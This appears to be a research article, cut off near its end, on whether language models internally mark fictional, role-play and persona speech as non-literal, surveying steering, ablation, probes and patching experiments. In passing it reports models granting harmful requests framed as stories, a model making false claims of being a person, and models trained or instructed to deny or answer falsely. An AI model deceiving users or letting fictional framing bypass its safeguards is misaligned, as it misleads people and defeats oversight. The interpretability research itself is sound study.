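# Steering Fiction, Role-Play and Persona Directions: A Causal Test of Whether Language Models Mark Speech as Non-Literal

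## Sincere speech, framed speech and what an internal mark would be

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The same network that answers questions as a chat assistant will also write stories and play characters when a user asks. It can therefore produce the sentence "I am frightened" in different contexts. The assistant might say it when a user asks how it is, or a girl lost in a cave might say it in a story the model is writing. The model might also say it while playing a soldier on the eve of battle at a user's request. Only the assistant's sentence looks like a report by the speaker about itself.

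Readers easily use the surrounding text to tell these cases apart. A network may also distinguish them, through an internal state that differs between the cases and shapes what it writes next. Researchers test this by altering a network's internal states while it runs and checking whether the output moves from one kind of speech to the other. The answer matters to anyone deciding how much weight to give a chatbot's statements about its feelings, and to developers whose models refuse a dangerous request made directly but may grant it inside a story.

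### Assertion, fiction, pretence and lying

Much of the vocabulary comes from speech act theory, the branch of philosophy that treats talking as a way of doing things, such as stating, asking, ordering and promising. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) asked where fiction fits. He compared a *New York Times* report with the opening of an Iris Murdoch novel, in which a lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden. The reporter makes an assertion, and under Searle's rules she commits herself to the truth of what she writes and to believing it. She must also be able to offer evidence for it, and it must not be something that she and her readers plainly know already. If she breaks one of these rules, readers can complain that she was wrong, was lying, had no grounds or wasted their time. None of these complaints applies to Murdoch, who has made no mistake even if no such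 lieutenant ever lived.

A sincere assertion is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true in its own voice. Framed speech takes place inside a story, a role or a game, and the frame releases the speaker from that commitment. Lying belongs with assertion, because a liar is still bound by the rules of assertion and breaks the one that requires belief. A novelist relies on separate conventions that suspend those rules without changing what the words mean. Searle described Murdoch as pretending to assert, in the way a man might pretend to be Nixon at charades rather than to get past the Secret Service. First-person fiction comes closest to what a chatbot does in a role, because when Conan Doyle writes as Dr Watson, he pretends to be Watson making assertions.

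Some philosophers treat storytelling as a speech act in its own right, on a par with asserting. Searle objected that every sentence would then need a second, fictional meaning for readers to learn. *Predelli on Fictional Discourse* defends the view against Stefano Predelli's arguments, which he developed partly from Searle's. The dispute is only a loose analogy for language models, and a network may not work as either theory describes. If Searle's account fits, one would look inside the network for ordinary assertion plus something that switches off its commitments, whereas on the rival account one would look for a different way of producing text from the start.

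Searle also held that the author's intention makes a text fiction, rather than any grammatical or semantic feature of its wording. A language model in a chat receives only text, so it has to infer the frame from clues such as a request for a story or a description of a role. When the model itself is writing, there is no author's intention unless something inside the network serves as one.

A frame also does not always apply to every sentence in a text. Searle determines what an author is committed to by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle makes no mistake if Watson never existed, but he does if he sends Holmes from Baker Street to Paddington by an impossible route. Searle also took the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina* to be a plain assertion by Tolstoy. A network that tracked frames properly would have to do so for each sentence, not just once at the start of the text.

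All this concerns what commits a speaker. How a mind keeps pretence apart from belief is a separate question, and *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, by Nichols and Stich, proposes a mechanism for it. In one of its examples, from the psychologist Alan Leslie, an experimenter "fills" two toy cups with pretend tea and turns one upside down. Two-year-olds asked to point to the empty cup choose the upturned one, though both cups were empty throughout. The child reasons inside the pretence without coming to believe that the other cup holds tea. Nichols and Stich explained this with a separate workspace in the mind, the "Possible World Box", which holds the premise of the game. The child's beliefs are added to the box after a filter removes or changes any that clash with the premise. The machinery that draws inferences from beliefs then works on the contents of the box in much the same way.

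When a game of pretence ends, its events do not become beliefs, a feature that Nichols and Stich call "cognitive quarantine". In their informal study, ten college students acted out restaurant scenes and similar situations, and all denied ever mistaking the game for reality. The quarantine is incomplete, because imagining danger can produce real fear, or something very like it. Other philosophers think that ordinary beliefs and desires, some of them about the game, can explain all of this without a separate mental "box" for pretence.

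### What a mark would have to do

Nichols and Stich use a "box" to group states that share a cluster of causal properties, and they point out that it need not be a place in the brain. A mark inside a language model is likewise best defined by what it does. A non-literal mark is an internal state that represents the current speech as framed and that the model uses in producing that speech. A state must meet both conditions to count. "Non-literal" here refers to what Searle called "nonserious" speech; he kept "nonliteral" for metaphor, which is a separate matter.

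The state must vary with the frame while the words stay the same. It should take one value when the assistant says "I am frightened" for itself and another when the girl in the cave says it. A state that rises whenever a text mentions fear doesn't meet this requirement, because it would rise in both cases.

The state must also affect what the model does next. Suppose the user steps out of the story and asks whether the model is afraid of caves, or whether something the soldier said about the battle is correct. If the state is a mark, the answer should change when someone alters the state and leaves the text alone. A state that differs between story and conversation but changes nothing when altered would be only a trace of the frame, like the typeface of a novel. Leaks are not evidence against a mark, at least in people.

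A model could also keep fiction and fact apart in its output without any internal mark. As it writes, it can draw on the earlier text of the conversation, including the original request for a story. Each new word might depend directly on that request, with no single state that represents "this is framed". A search for one internal switch would then find nothing.

### Hidden states, directions and probes

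A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or emojis. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers (thousands in a large model), which the next layer updates, partly using information from earlier tokens. This list is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer.

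A hidden state *h* is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a fixed vector *v* in that space. The dot product *h·v*, which multiplies the two number by number and adds up the products, measures how far the state lies along the direction. If *h·v* tends to be high for true statements and low for false ones, truth appears to vary along *v*.

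A probe turns this into a classifier. The simplest kind computes a score *s = w·h + b* from the hidden state *h*, with the weights *w* and offset *b* learned from labelled examples, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The weights are themselves a direction. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built truth probes of this sort from 800 true and 800 false statements. They used the hidden state at the last token of each statement, at a layer they chose by comparing probes' performance across the middle of the network, and rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They acknowledged that such a probe may track something close to truth, such as coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

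These details show why differences between hidden states are weak evidence of a mark. Each hidden state carries information from earlier tokens, so the states over "frightened" will differ between the assistant's answer, the girl's cry and the soldier's confession simply because the preceding texts differ. A candidate for the mark has to shift in the same way across many stories and roles, whatever the subject. A probe can test for that on fresh examples, but it cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds.

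### The Assistant as a character

So far, the assistant's sentence has been the plain case and the other two have been departures from it. The two most influential descriptions of chat models cast doubt on this contrast.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, described dialogue with a language model as role-play. In their simplest set-up, a hidden prompt introduces a conversation between a user and a helpful AI, and the network continues the script with what such a character would plausibly say. The network does not settle on a specific character beforehand. Similarly, in a game of twenty questions, it can answer without choosing an object, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the object may be different. Shanahan and colleagues concluded that the underlying network has no authentic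 voice and that it is "role-play all the way down". They took no position on whether the network explicitly represents the characters, so their description neither predicts a non-literal mark nor rules one out.

They were writing about base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants, and they said it was unclear how assistant training would affect their account. Current chat models have had a great deal of this training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the account to them. On this view, a network learns during pre-training to simulate many personas, meaning characters in whose voice it can write. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Users are then talking, roughly, to a character in a story that the network generates.

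Marks and colleagues applied this to emotional language. Anthropic's Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's training that directly rewards such outbursts, and some of Gemini's seem to hurt its performance. They propose that the network models the Assistant as somewhat human and predicts what a human in that position would express. If so, the network produces the Assistant's "I am frightened" in the same way as the girl's. Other experiments have found a direction that separates the Assistant from other roles, but this does not show that the network distinguishes sincere speech from acting.

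The persona selection model is a working hypothesis by researchers at the company whose models supply much of the evidence, and they say they are unsure how complete it is. Some of their own observations fit poorly with its simplest version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in the user's voice that stops just before the result of a coin toss. Heads means the next task is a probability exercise, and tails means it is a script to poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the same network before its assistant training gave roughly even odds across variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences seem to influence text that is not in the Assistant's voice, so the default persona has a less sharp boundary than the word "character" suggests.

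Pretending normally needs somebody who pretends. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, compare chatbot characters with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum a bard. They argue that the queen has no mind of her own, because the two players' minds explain the game more simply than those minds plus two more for the characters. In a chat with a model, it is much less clear who, if anyone, is playing the character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of answers, from a network with aims of its own that wears the Assistant as a mask to a neutral engine with nobody behind the character. In an intermediate case, one persona plays another, and then even the Assistant's ordinary answers would be framed speech.

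The word "sincere" is still useful for chat models, but it now needs one of two meanings. In the default-voice sense, a sentence is sincere when the model produces it as the Assistant, outside any story or requested role. In the represented-truth sense, a sentence is sincere when it agrees with what the model's internal states represent as true, whichever character is speaking. These senses correspond roughly to Searle's requirements that a reporter stand behind her statement and that she believe it. A person has one voice of her own and one set of beliefs, so we seldom need to separate the two requirements for her.

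A model can easily speak outside its default voice and still say what it represents as true. If a model playing Darwin writes that species change through natural selection, the sentence agrees with modern knowledge and presumably with what the network represents as true. If the same Darwin affirms the luminiferous aether, the substance that Victorian physicists thought carried light, the sentence is outside the default voice and probably also conflicts with what the network represents as true, unless the role shifts that representation. Sturgeon and colleagues set out to measure whether it does.

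The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. Marks and colleagues describe how a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods "in person" and was wearing a navy blazer. Nobody is reported to have asked it to play a human shopkeeper, so the claim was in the default voice. The claim was false, but only an examination of the model's internal states could establish whether they represented it as false.

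Even the phrase "what the model represents as true" needs care. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training rewards the network for answering well in general and for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to have Alice lie, or it could learn to switch to Bob for that topic, in which case no character lies even though the information is still in the network. A user would see the same denial either way.

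"I am frightened" is harder still, because truth probes are trained on statements whose truth people can check, and there is no agreed way to check this one when a model produces it. When the Assistant says it, the default-voice sense applies fairly clearly, but the represented-truth sense does so only if the network represents some state of its own that the sentence could match.

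## How a direction is found, added, removed, capped or swapped

Most interventions on a model's hidden states act along a direction, so the experimenter has to find one first.

### Finding the direction

The usual method takes a difference of averages. The experimenter runs the model on two sets of texts, one framed and one unframed, and records the hidden state at the same layer each time. The direction is the average over the framed texts minus the average over the unframed ones:

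*v = (mean of h over framed texts) − (mean of h over unframed texts)*

This example uses invented states with two numbers each instead of thousands. "I am frightened" produces the state (2, 5) when a girl in a story says it and (0, 1) in an ordinary chat. "The bridge is closed" produces (5, 3) in a story and (1, −1) in a chat. The framed average is (3.5, 4) and the unframed average is (0.5, 0), so the difference is (3, 4). Dividing that vector by its length, 5, gives a unit vector (one of length 1), *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product *h·v* with a unit vector is called the projection. It is 5.3 for the framed average and 0.3 for the unframed average.

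Averaging cancels whatever varies among the texts within a set and keeps whatever consistently separates the two sets. If the framed texts were all about caves and the unframed ones about spreadsheets, *v* would partly be a direction for caves, so the content of the two sets has to match. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had each model answer the same 240 questions as itself and in many roles, and took the difference between the averages. The questions match, but the answers don't, because a pirate and an assistant choose different words. The direction may therefore include some vocabulary and style as well as the persona. A framing study can match the content more closely by putting the identical sentence after different openings. The openings still differ in wording, so the experimenter needs many of them to keep *v* from becoming a direction for "Once upon a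 time".

The experimenter must also choose which tokens and which layer to take the direction from. Lu and colleagues averaged over every token of the response. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used only the token that carries the answer, then searched for the layer where the direction most affected behaviour. In three of Raj's four chat models, the best layers were about 35% to 52% of the way through the network, and in the fourth they were 63% to 70%. A single number in the hidden state can also dominate a direction. In the model used in *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a study of an AI agent tempted into collusion, one number was far larger than the rest. The difference in that number between agents that colluded and agents that did not was mostly noise, but it made up most of the direction in half of the tests.

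### Adding, removing and capping

Steering by addition changes each hidden state to

*h′ = h + αv*

where the strength *α* sets how far to push, and a negative *α* pushes the other way. Suppose a chat reply has the state *h* = (2, 1). Its projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, nearer the unframed average than the framed one. Adding 3*v* gives (3.8, 3.4), with a projection of 5. The experimenter makes this change at one layer, at every token or only from the start of the answer, and the later layers then compute from the altered states.

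Whether a strength of 3 is large depends on the length of the hidden state. The state (2, 1) is about 2.2 long, so the added vector is longer than the state, and a real network would probably produce nonsense. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state at that layer. He fixed this fraction at 0.20 in one set of experiments.

Ablation removes the part of the state that lies along the direction:

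*h′ = h − (h·v)v*

Here *v* must have length 1, or the formula removes the wrong amount. For the example state it gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto *v* is 0. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) describes the standard version, which applies the formula at every token and every layer so that a later layer can't add the component back. Ablation also shortens the state, here from 2.2 to 1. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) rescales the shortened state to its original length.

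Zero is not necessarily a neutral value. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a zero activation has no special meaning and that replacing a value with its average is slightly more principled. In the invented example the unframed average is 0.3, so removing the component leaves the state close to where ordinary chat would put it. If that average were 3, a projection of 0 would be further from both kinds of text than they are from each other. A framing study can avoid this problem by setting the projection to the unframed average. With the example's average of 0.3, this gives (0.98, −0.36).

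Activation capping moves a state only if its projection is past a limit *τ*. Lu and colleagues use

*h′ = h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)*

With *τ* = 4, the example state's projection is 2 too low, so the formula adds 2*v* and gives (3.2, 2.6). A state whose projection is already 5 doesn't change, because the smaller of 1 and 0 is 0. Despite its name, this version sets a floor. Replacing "min" with "max" sets a ceiling instead, and a ceiling of 1 would move the example state to (1.4, 0.2).

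To choose the limit, Lu and colleagues recorded the projections of many responses, some in the default persona and some in other roles, and set the floor at the 25th percentile. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to see useful effects, such as fewer harmful answers to role-play prompts. Floors calibrated on English did not carry over to other languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026). A floor calibrated on one genre of fiction might similarly fail on another.

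### Swapping states and changing features

Swapping, or activation patching, replaces a hidden state with one saved from another run of the model, instead of one calculated by a formula. In Heimersheim and Nanda's description, the experimenter runs the model on one prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on a similar prompt that differs in one respect. The experimenter overwrites selected states in the second run with the saved ones and checks how the output changes. In their example, states from "The Louvre is in" replace states in a run on "The Colosseum is in", to see which of them move the answer from Rome towards Paris. To test framing, the experimenter would take a story and a chat that both contain "I am frightened", copy the state over "frightened" from the story into the chat, then ask the model directly whether it is afraid.

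Replacing the whole state brings over everything the story run had computed by that point, the cave included. A narrower swap moves only the part along *v*:

*h′ = h + (h_story·v − h·v)v*

If the story state is (3, 4), its projection is 5, and the chat state (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4). That is the same result as adding 3*v*, but here the strength comes from a real story and varies by prompt.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a way the narrow swap can mislead. A mark must vary with the frame and influence the output, but a single vector can do both by combining two unrelated components. One varies with the frame but has no effect on later layers, and the other affects the output but has nothing to do with framing. The swap then changes the output, even though the model never uses the direction this way without intervention.

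Among studies that swap whole states, *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a framing study, although its frames are instructions, not fictions. The researchers asked two models to pick either the right or the wrong options for the same multiple-choice questions. They ended each prompt with an extra token that had no learned meaning, padded the instructions so that this token always had the same position, and swapped its states between paired prompts across a band of middle and later layers. On a Chinese medical exam, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 80.3% when asked for the right options and from 74.4% to 77.5% when asked for the wrong ones. On general-knowledge questions the gains were about one point. The final token's state therefore affects the answer, but it may also hold much of what the model has already worked out about the question, so the gain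 need not come from the framing.

Researchers can also work with the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. This is a second network, trained to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of many fixed directions, of which only a few are active at any one time:

*h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …*

Here *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is how active that feature is. To set feature *i* to a new level *f\**, the experimenter adds *(f\* − fᵢ)dᵢ* to the state and leaves the rest unchanged. This method doesn't require choosing contrasting texts in advance. People or other models label the features afterwards, based on the texts in which they are active, so a label such as "role-play" is a guess about what the feature represents.

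Such features can detect a framing that does not affect the decision. *A Push Down the Mountain* found 23 to 59 features per layer that distinguished requests worded as avoiding a loss from requests worded as making a gain. Mostly different features separated agents that complied from those that did not, and steering along the framing direction did not change the decision. Detection and steering are more closely linked for simpler concepts. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), how easily a concept could be read from a model's states predicted how far steering could move it, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

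### Whether the direction is enough, and whether it is needed

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to make a plain chat read like framed speech when nothing else changes. Ablating it tests whether it is necessary for a story to behave like a story. Similarly, copying story states into a chat tests sufficiency for the framed behaviour, and copying chat states into a story tests necessity.

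Knowing that adding a direction produces a behaviour doesn't tell us whether removing it would stop that behaviour, or vice versa. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a successful swap shows only one way to control a behaviour, because several routes inside a network may each be able to produce it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates, and their reasoning also applies to framing. Suppose a model treats a sentence as framed only when one state represents a story *and* another represents a speaking character. Adding either state alone to a chat would do nothing, but removing either from a story would end the framed behaviour. If either state were enough, adding one to a chat would work, but removing one from a story that has both would not.

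If removing a direction doesn't change the model's behavior, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't mark speech as non-literal. Other components can take over part of the lost work, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that they restore about 70% of it. The property may also occupy several directions, so removing one leaves the rest. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the single direction as a special case and gives formulas for adding or removing several together.

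An ablation may succeed only because the intervention broke something. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* includes two checks for this. The first runs all the intervention code but changes nothing, so the output should stay the same. The second records the projection, removes the component and then puts it back. In the invented example, adding 2*v* to (0.8, −0.6) restores (2, 1). The paper's version does not restore the original exactly, because it stretches the state and puts the same recorded value back at every token. The fraction of the behaviour that returns measures how much of the loss was due to that one number.

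### The controls a framing study needs

Almost any large disturbance will change what a model writes, so the usual control is a random vector of the same length. Across 109 settings, Raj found that the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, while the random ones raised it by almost nothing. Two harder controls also had average effects close to zero. One was each direction rebuilt after randomly reversing the labels within pairs of examples, and the other was random vectors adjusted to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction did.

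Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by different amounts, because it is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) add in *SteerCheck* that a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, which makes it a weak comparison. They tested a direction against flattery in Qwen3-14B, with every vector matched for disturbance. None of 320 random vectors had as large an effect, but 4 of 320 vectors with randomly reversed labels did, and all four pointed nearly the same way as the real direction. Raj's averages are consistent with this, because reversed-label vectors point towards the target about as often as away from it and their effects cancel. A study should therefore report the whole spread of effects. Another useful comparison is a real direction for something else, rescaled to the same length, which *When Does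 Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses alongside random ones. A study of fiction could use directions for sadness or old-fashioned prose.

The experimenter should also try several strengths of positive and negative steering. If *v* represents the frame, stronger steering should move the output further, and negative steering should move it the opposite way. Raj's directions passed this test for flattery in free-form answers, where a judge model's scores rose from 1.35 under negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 under positive steering, on a scale from 0 to 4. They failed it for invented facts, where positive and negative steering both raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08, even though the same directions had worked on multiple-choice questions.

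Fluency checks matter more for framing than for most subjects, because a model that makes things up under strong steering could easily pass for one that has begun telling a story. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian steered summaries written by thirteen models. At high strengths, the models first made up facts that suited the property being steered, then fell into repeating words associated with it. An experimenter who counts invented events as a sign of fiction would be measuring this damage, and perplexity (how unlikely a text looks to a language model) may not reveal it if the invented sentences are fluent. Direct factual questions with known answers would help, as would tests of unrelated skills. In Raj's study, settings that had stayed within a strict limit on losses in three standard tests still lowered scores on school mathematics problems by about 10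 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 individual drops were distinguishable from chance.

Held-out prompts show whether a direction works beyond the material it came from. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of examples, kept them fixed, and measured the effect on another. The average gain was nearly the same, 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the second. But when he built flattery directions from one subject area and tested them on another, among the cases that had clearly worked to begin with, the typical direction kept less than half of its effect. A direction built from fairy tales should therefore be tested on crime fiction and stage dialogue before anyone calls it a direction for fiction, and on requested roles before anyone calls it a mark of non-literal speech.

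### Prompts and steering as shifts in the odds

A user can also bring about role-play by asking for it. Braun and colleagues found that combining a prompt with an added vector gave stronger control than either alone. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They suppose that a model assigns some probability to a hidden concept, such as a particular persona, applying to the current text. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept, while steering changes its initial probability. The two effects add in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the concept applies and the probability that it does not.

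In an example with invented numbers, the log-odds for "this is role-play" start at −3. The formula that converts a probe's score into a probability also converts log-odds, and here it gives 0.05. A framing prompt adds 2, which raises the log-odds to −1 and the probability to 0.27. Steering then adds 3, which raises the log-odds to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Steering without the prompt would raise the log-odds only to 0, a probability of 0.50.

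Bigelow and colleagues' own equation is

*log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)*

where *b* is the starting value, *m* the strength of steering, *a* its effect per unit and *N* the number of examples in the prompt. The constants *γ* and *α* describe how quickly the examples count as evidence (*α* is not the steering strength here). The illustration simplifies this in several ways. It gives one framing sentence a fixed value of +2, whereas the equation counts examples, each worth less than the one before. If *α* were 0.5, it would take four times as many examples to double the evidence. The illustration also treats the starting value as known, whereas Bigelow and colleagues estimated all four constants from the models' answers.

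The equation fits their data closely. They asked models whether they would say various statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, after showing them between 0 and 128 examples of answers in that persona. When fitted to answers at some steering strengths, the equation predicted the average answers at other strengths with a correlation of 0.98. It fails when steering is strong. For Llama 3.1 8B, it held for strengths between −3 and 3 on some personas but only between −1.5 and 1.5 on others, and beyond those limits the answers moved towards an even split. The equation also describes averages over many prompts rather than single conversations, and the tasks involved no stories, so applying it to fiction is an extrapolation.

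If the account does carry over, the same push will have a large or small effect depending on the prompt. Adding 3 to the log-odds raises the probability of role-play from 0.27 to 0.88 after a weak hint, but only from 0.88 to 0.99 when it is already high. An experimenter who steers only inside explicit stories could wrongly conclude that a direction does nothing, because the probability there is already close to 1. Ambiguous prompts give a fairer test because they leave the probability room to rise.

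The account leaves open whether there is a single mark. The equation only sums its terms, so it would fit equally well whether a prompt and a vector act on one internal state or work by separate routes that meet at the output. Ablation could distinguish the two, because if removing the part of the hidden states along *v* cancelled the prompt's +2, the prompt would have been working through that direction. Bigelow and colleagues steered only by addition, so they did not run this test.

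## What a steering result shows that an accurate probe does not

Suppose a probe reads the hidden states over "I am frightened" and tells the girl in the cave from the Assistant 99 times out of 100. This accuracy supports only the claim that the frame is readable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the hidden states. The model may also use what the classifier reads, so that changing that part of the state changes the output. Steering and ablation can support this second claim. Finally, the model may use it as a mark of non-literal speech. Changing it should then switch the model between treating the sentence as something put forward as true and treating it as a line in a story. Whether steering and ablation support this third claim depends on what else the experimenter measures.

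### Readable information that does little work

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured how much the features a probe reads differ from the features the model uses. They instructed Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, to answer falsely about factual statements, and took a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They split the probe into SAE features and ranked them twice, once by how closely each feature's direction lined up with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to the feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though chance would give about 2.

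Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the figures were 12% for features high on both lists, 9% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones, so the probe-only features also had some effect on the model's answers.

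The model therefore uses the shared features, but perhaps not as a record of truth. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, with no gain in accuracy. Tiwari and colleagues describe the effect as control over the output rather than a return to honesty. A fiction direction could fall short in the same way if adding it only made replies open like stories.

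Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B answers correctly in most attempts but gets wrong in some long chains of reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tested 29 ways of steering against the failures on 1,273 questions, and none noticeably improved the answers. The same code did steer refusal, so a bug is unlikely to explain the result.

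Erasing the signal, however, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model apparently uses that part of its state, but for answering questions in general. About 88% of the direction coincided with a broader one separating correct from incorrect answers. Ablating a fiction direction might likewise make a story worse by removing something the model needs for any writing.

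### An argument for a mark, and four rivals

To get from use to a mark, an experimenter needs four premises about the candidate direction:

1. It separates framed from sincere speech on held-out texts with matched content.
2. Adding it makes sincere speech framed, and ablating it makes framed speech sincere.
3. Content, fluency and style stay the same, and random vectors do not have the same effect.
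4. Later behaviour follows the new frame. For example, the model's answers change when a user steps out of the story, or asks it to reason from what it said.

If all four hold, a non-literal mark would explain them well. They could also hold without one, so the argument is only as strong as the case against other explanations, four of which are plausible.

The direction might carry a theatrical style, which readers could mistake for fiction. Lu and colleagues saw such a style when they steered models strongly away from the Assistant. The direction might instead select another speaker, such as a sailor who believes every word he says, or only raise the probability of certain output words. It might also suppress trained disclaimers. Chat models often learn to follow a claim of feeling with a line about being an AI, and removing that line would make "I am frightened" sound quite different even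 if the model still treated the speech as literal or non-literal just as before.

The table compares these explanations using the sentence "The bridge is closed". In the last column, the experimenter steers only while the model processes that sentence, then stops steering and asks the model whether the bridge is really closed.

| What the direction carries | Where its projection is high | Effect of adding it to a chat | Answer to the later question |
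|---|---|---|---|
| Non-literal mark | Framed sentences in any style, whoever speaks | The sentence becomes a line in a story or game | "I don't know, that was only in the story" |
| Theatrical style | Ornate writing, including sincere speeches, but not plainly written fiction | Grander prose with the same content | "Yes" |
| Another speaker | Anything the Assistant doesn't say, including sincere letters | Somebody else talks | "Yes, I saw the barrier myself" |
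| Output words | Just before words typical of fiction | More words such as "once" and "whispered" | Unchanged |
| Trained disclaimers | Topics on which models learn to disclaim, such as feelings | Disclaimers appear or vanish | Unchanged for the bridge, but a stock line about being an AI if the sentence was about fear |

Even without steering, matched, held-out texts can count against several rival explanations of a probe's accuracy, provided the experimenter breaks the usual links between fiction, ornate prose and unfamiliar speakers. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) illustrates the problem in robot-control models. If a red mug is the target in every training example, a probe for the target's position can score well by always giving the mug's position. The paper's stricter test changes the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" and checks whether the same probe, without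 retraining, now gives the bowl's position. A framing study could similarly test its probe on a plainly written story and an ornate but sincere eulogy.

All four rivals can pass the test of control in both directions. For example, adding a direction for a sailor's voice makes the model talk like a sailor, and removing it brings back the Assistant. A judge who scores only whether the reply "sounds like fiction" would record a success each time.

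Holding style and fluency constant counts against the theatrical explanation. But neither this control nor a comparison with random vectors rules out a vector that produces a plain-spoken sailor persona, or one that removes disclaimers and leaves fluent, on-topic text. Separating these cases from a mark requires the later question, because the sailor would vouch for the bridge and a model with a working mark should not. Most of the argument therefore depends on the premise about that question.

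### Changing a state or pushing the answer

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tests later behaviour in a setting without stories, where the correct effect of an edit is known. Shih, Winnicki and Darve fine-tuned models of about 7 billion parameters on a puzzle. Each prompt gives a starting position and a list of moves, and the model writes the position after each move. One part of the position depends only on which moves were made. A further bit (0 or 1) also depends on their order, so the model has to track it.

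The researchers edited the hidden state at the token that records this bit so that it encoded the opposite value, without changing the visible text. A model that uses the edited value should apply the next move to that value. The fine-tuned Qwen model did so in 80% of test cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

Two controls tested whether the edit had given the model a position or only an answer. In one, the researchers kept the edited position and changed the next move, and the model's next position changed to match. In the other, they copied in a state from a real run whose next step conflicted with the current move. The model followed the current move in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 90% under the other. In the rest, it followed the copied run's next step.

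The probe's accuracy on the two comparison models did not show that they used the bit. In both the original model and one fine-tuned only on final answers, a probe could read the bit at the edited token perfectly, because the token itself contains it. But the same edits left the next step at chance in both models. Only the model that had learned to write out its positions used the value there.

The paper contrasts this with a common kind of steering vector, built by averaging the outputs of a few influential components while a model performs a task such as translating into Spanish. In the puzzle, such a vector produced the intended next position in 64% of held-out cases, compared with 80% for direct edits. But at most 13% of the change it made (measured by squared length) lay in the part of the state that the direct edits had altered. Someone who looked only at the outputs could have mistaken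 one intervention for the other.

In another test, the researchers gave models a task with two arbitrary output labels, then reversed which label stood for the correct answer. Without steering, the models mostly followed the new assignment. But the steering effect did not reverse with the labels, and part of it stayed tied to the same literal label, as the output-words explanation predicts. A framing study can use the same method by asking whether a sentence was "A: real" or "B: pretend" and swapping the letters in half of the trials.

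An intervention can also change a model's next few words without changing its conclusion. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping a hidden state changed which candidate answer a model mentioned next in its reasoning. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases with the swap and 0.3% without any intervention. The paper does not conclude that the final answer is insensitive to the swapped state, because the swap was exploratory and the researchers had not decided beforehand how small an effect would count as none.

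One way to test a fiction direction is to steer with it while the model reads "The bridge is closed", then ask whether to take another route home, who said that the bridge was closed, and how many words the sentence has. If the direction marks the sentence as fiction, the advice about the route should change, the speaker should become a character, and the word count should stay the same. A vector that only makes particular words more likely could not easily produce that pattern.

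### Does better separation predict better steering?

If separation correlated with steering success, an experimenter could use probes to choose which directions to test. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found a close link between the two for simple concepts, but two studies of behaviours and character traits disagree.

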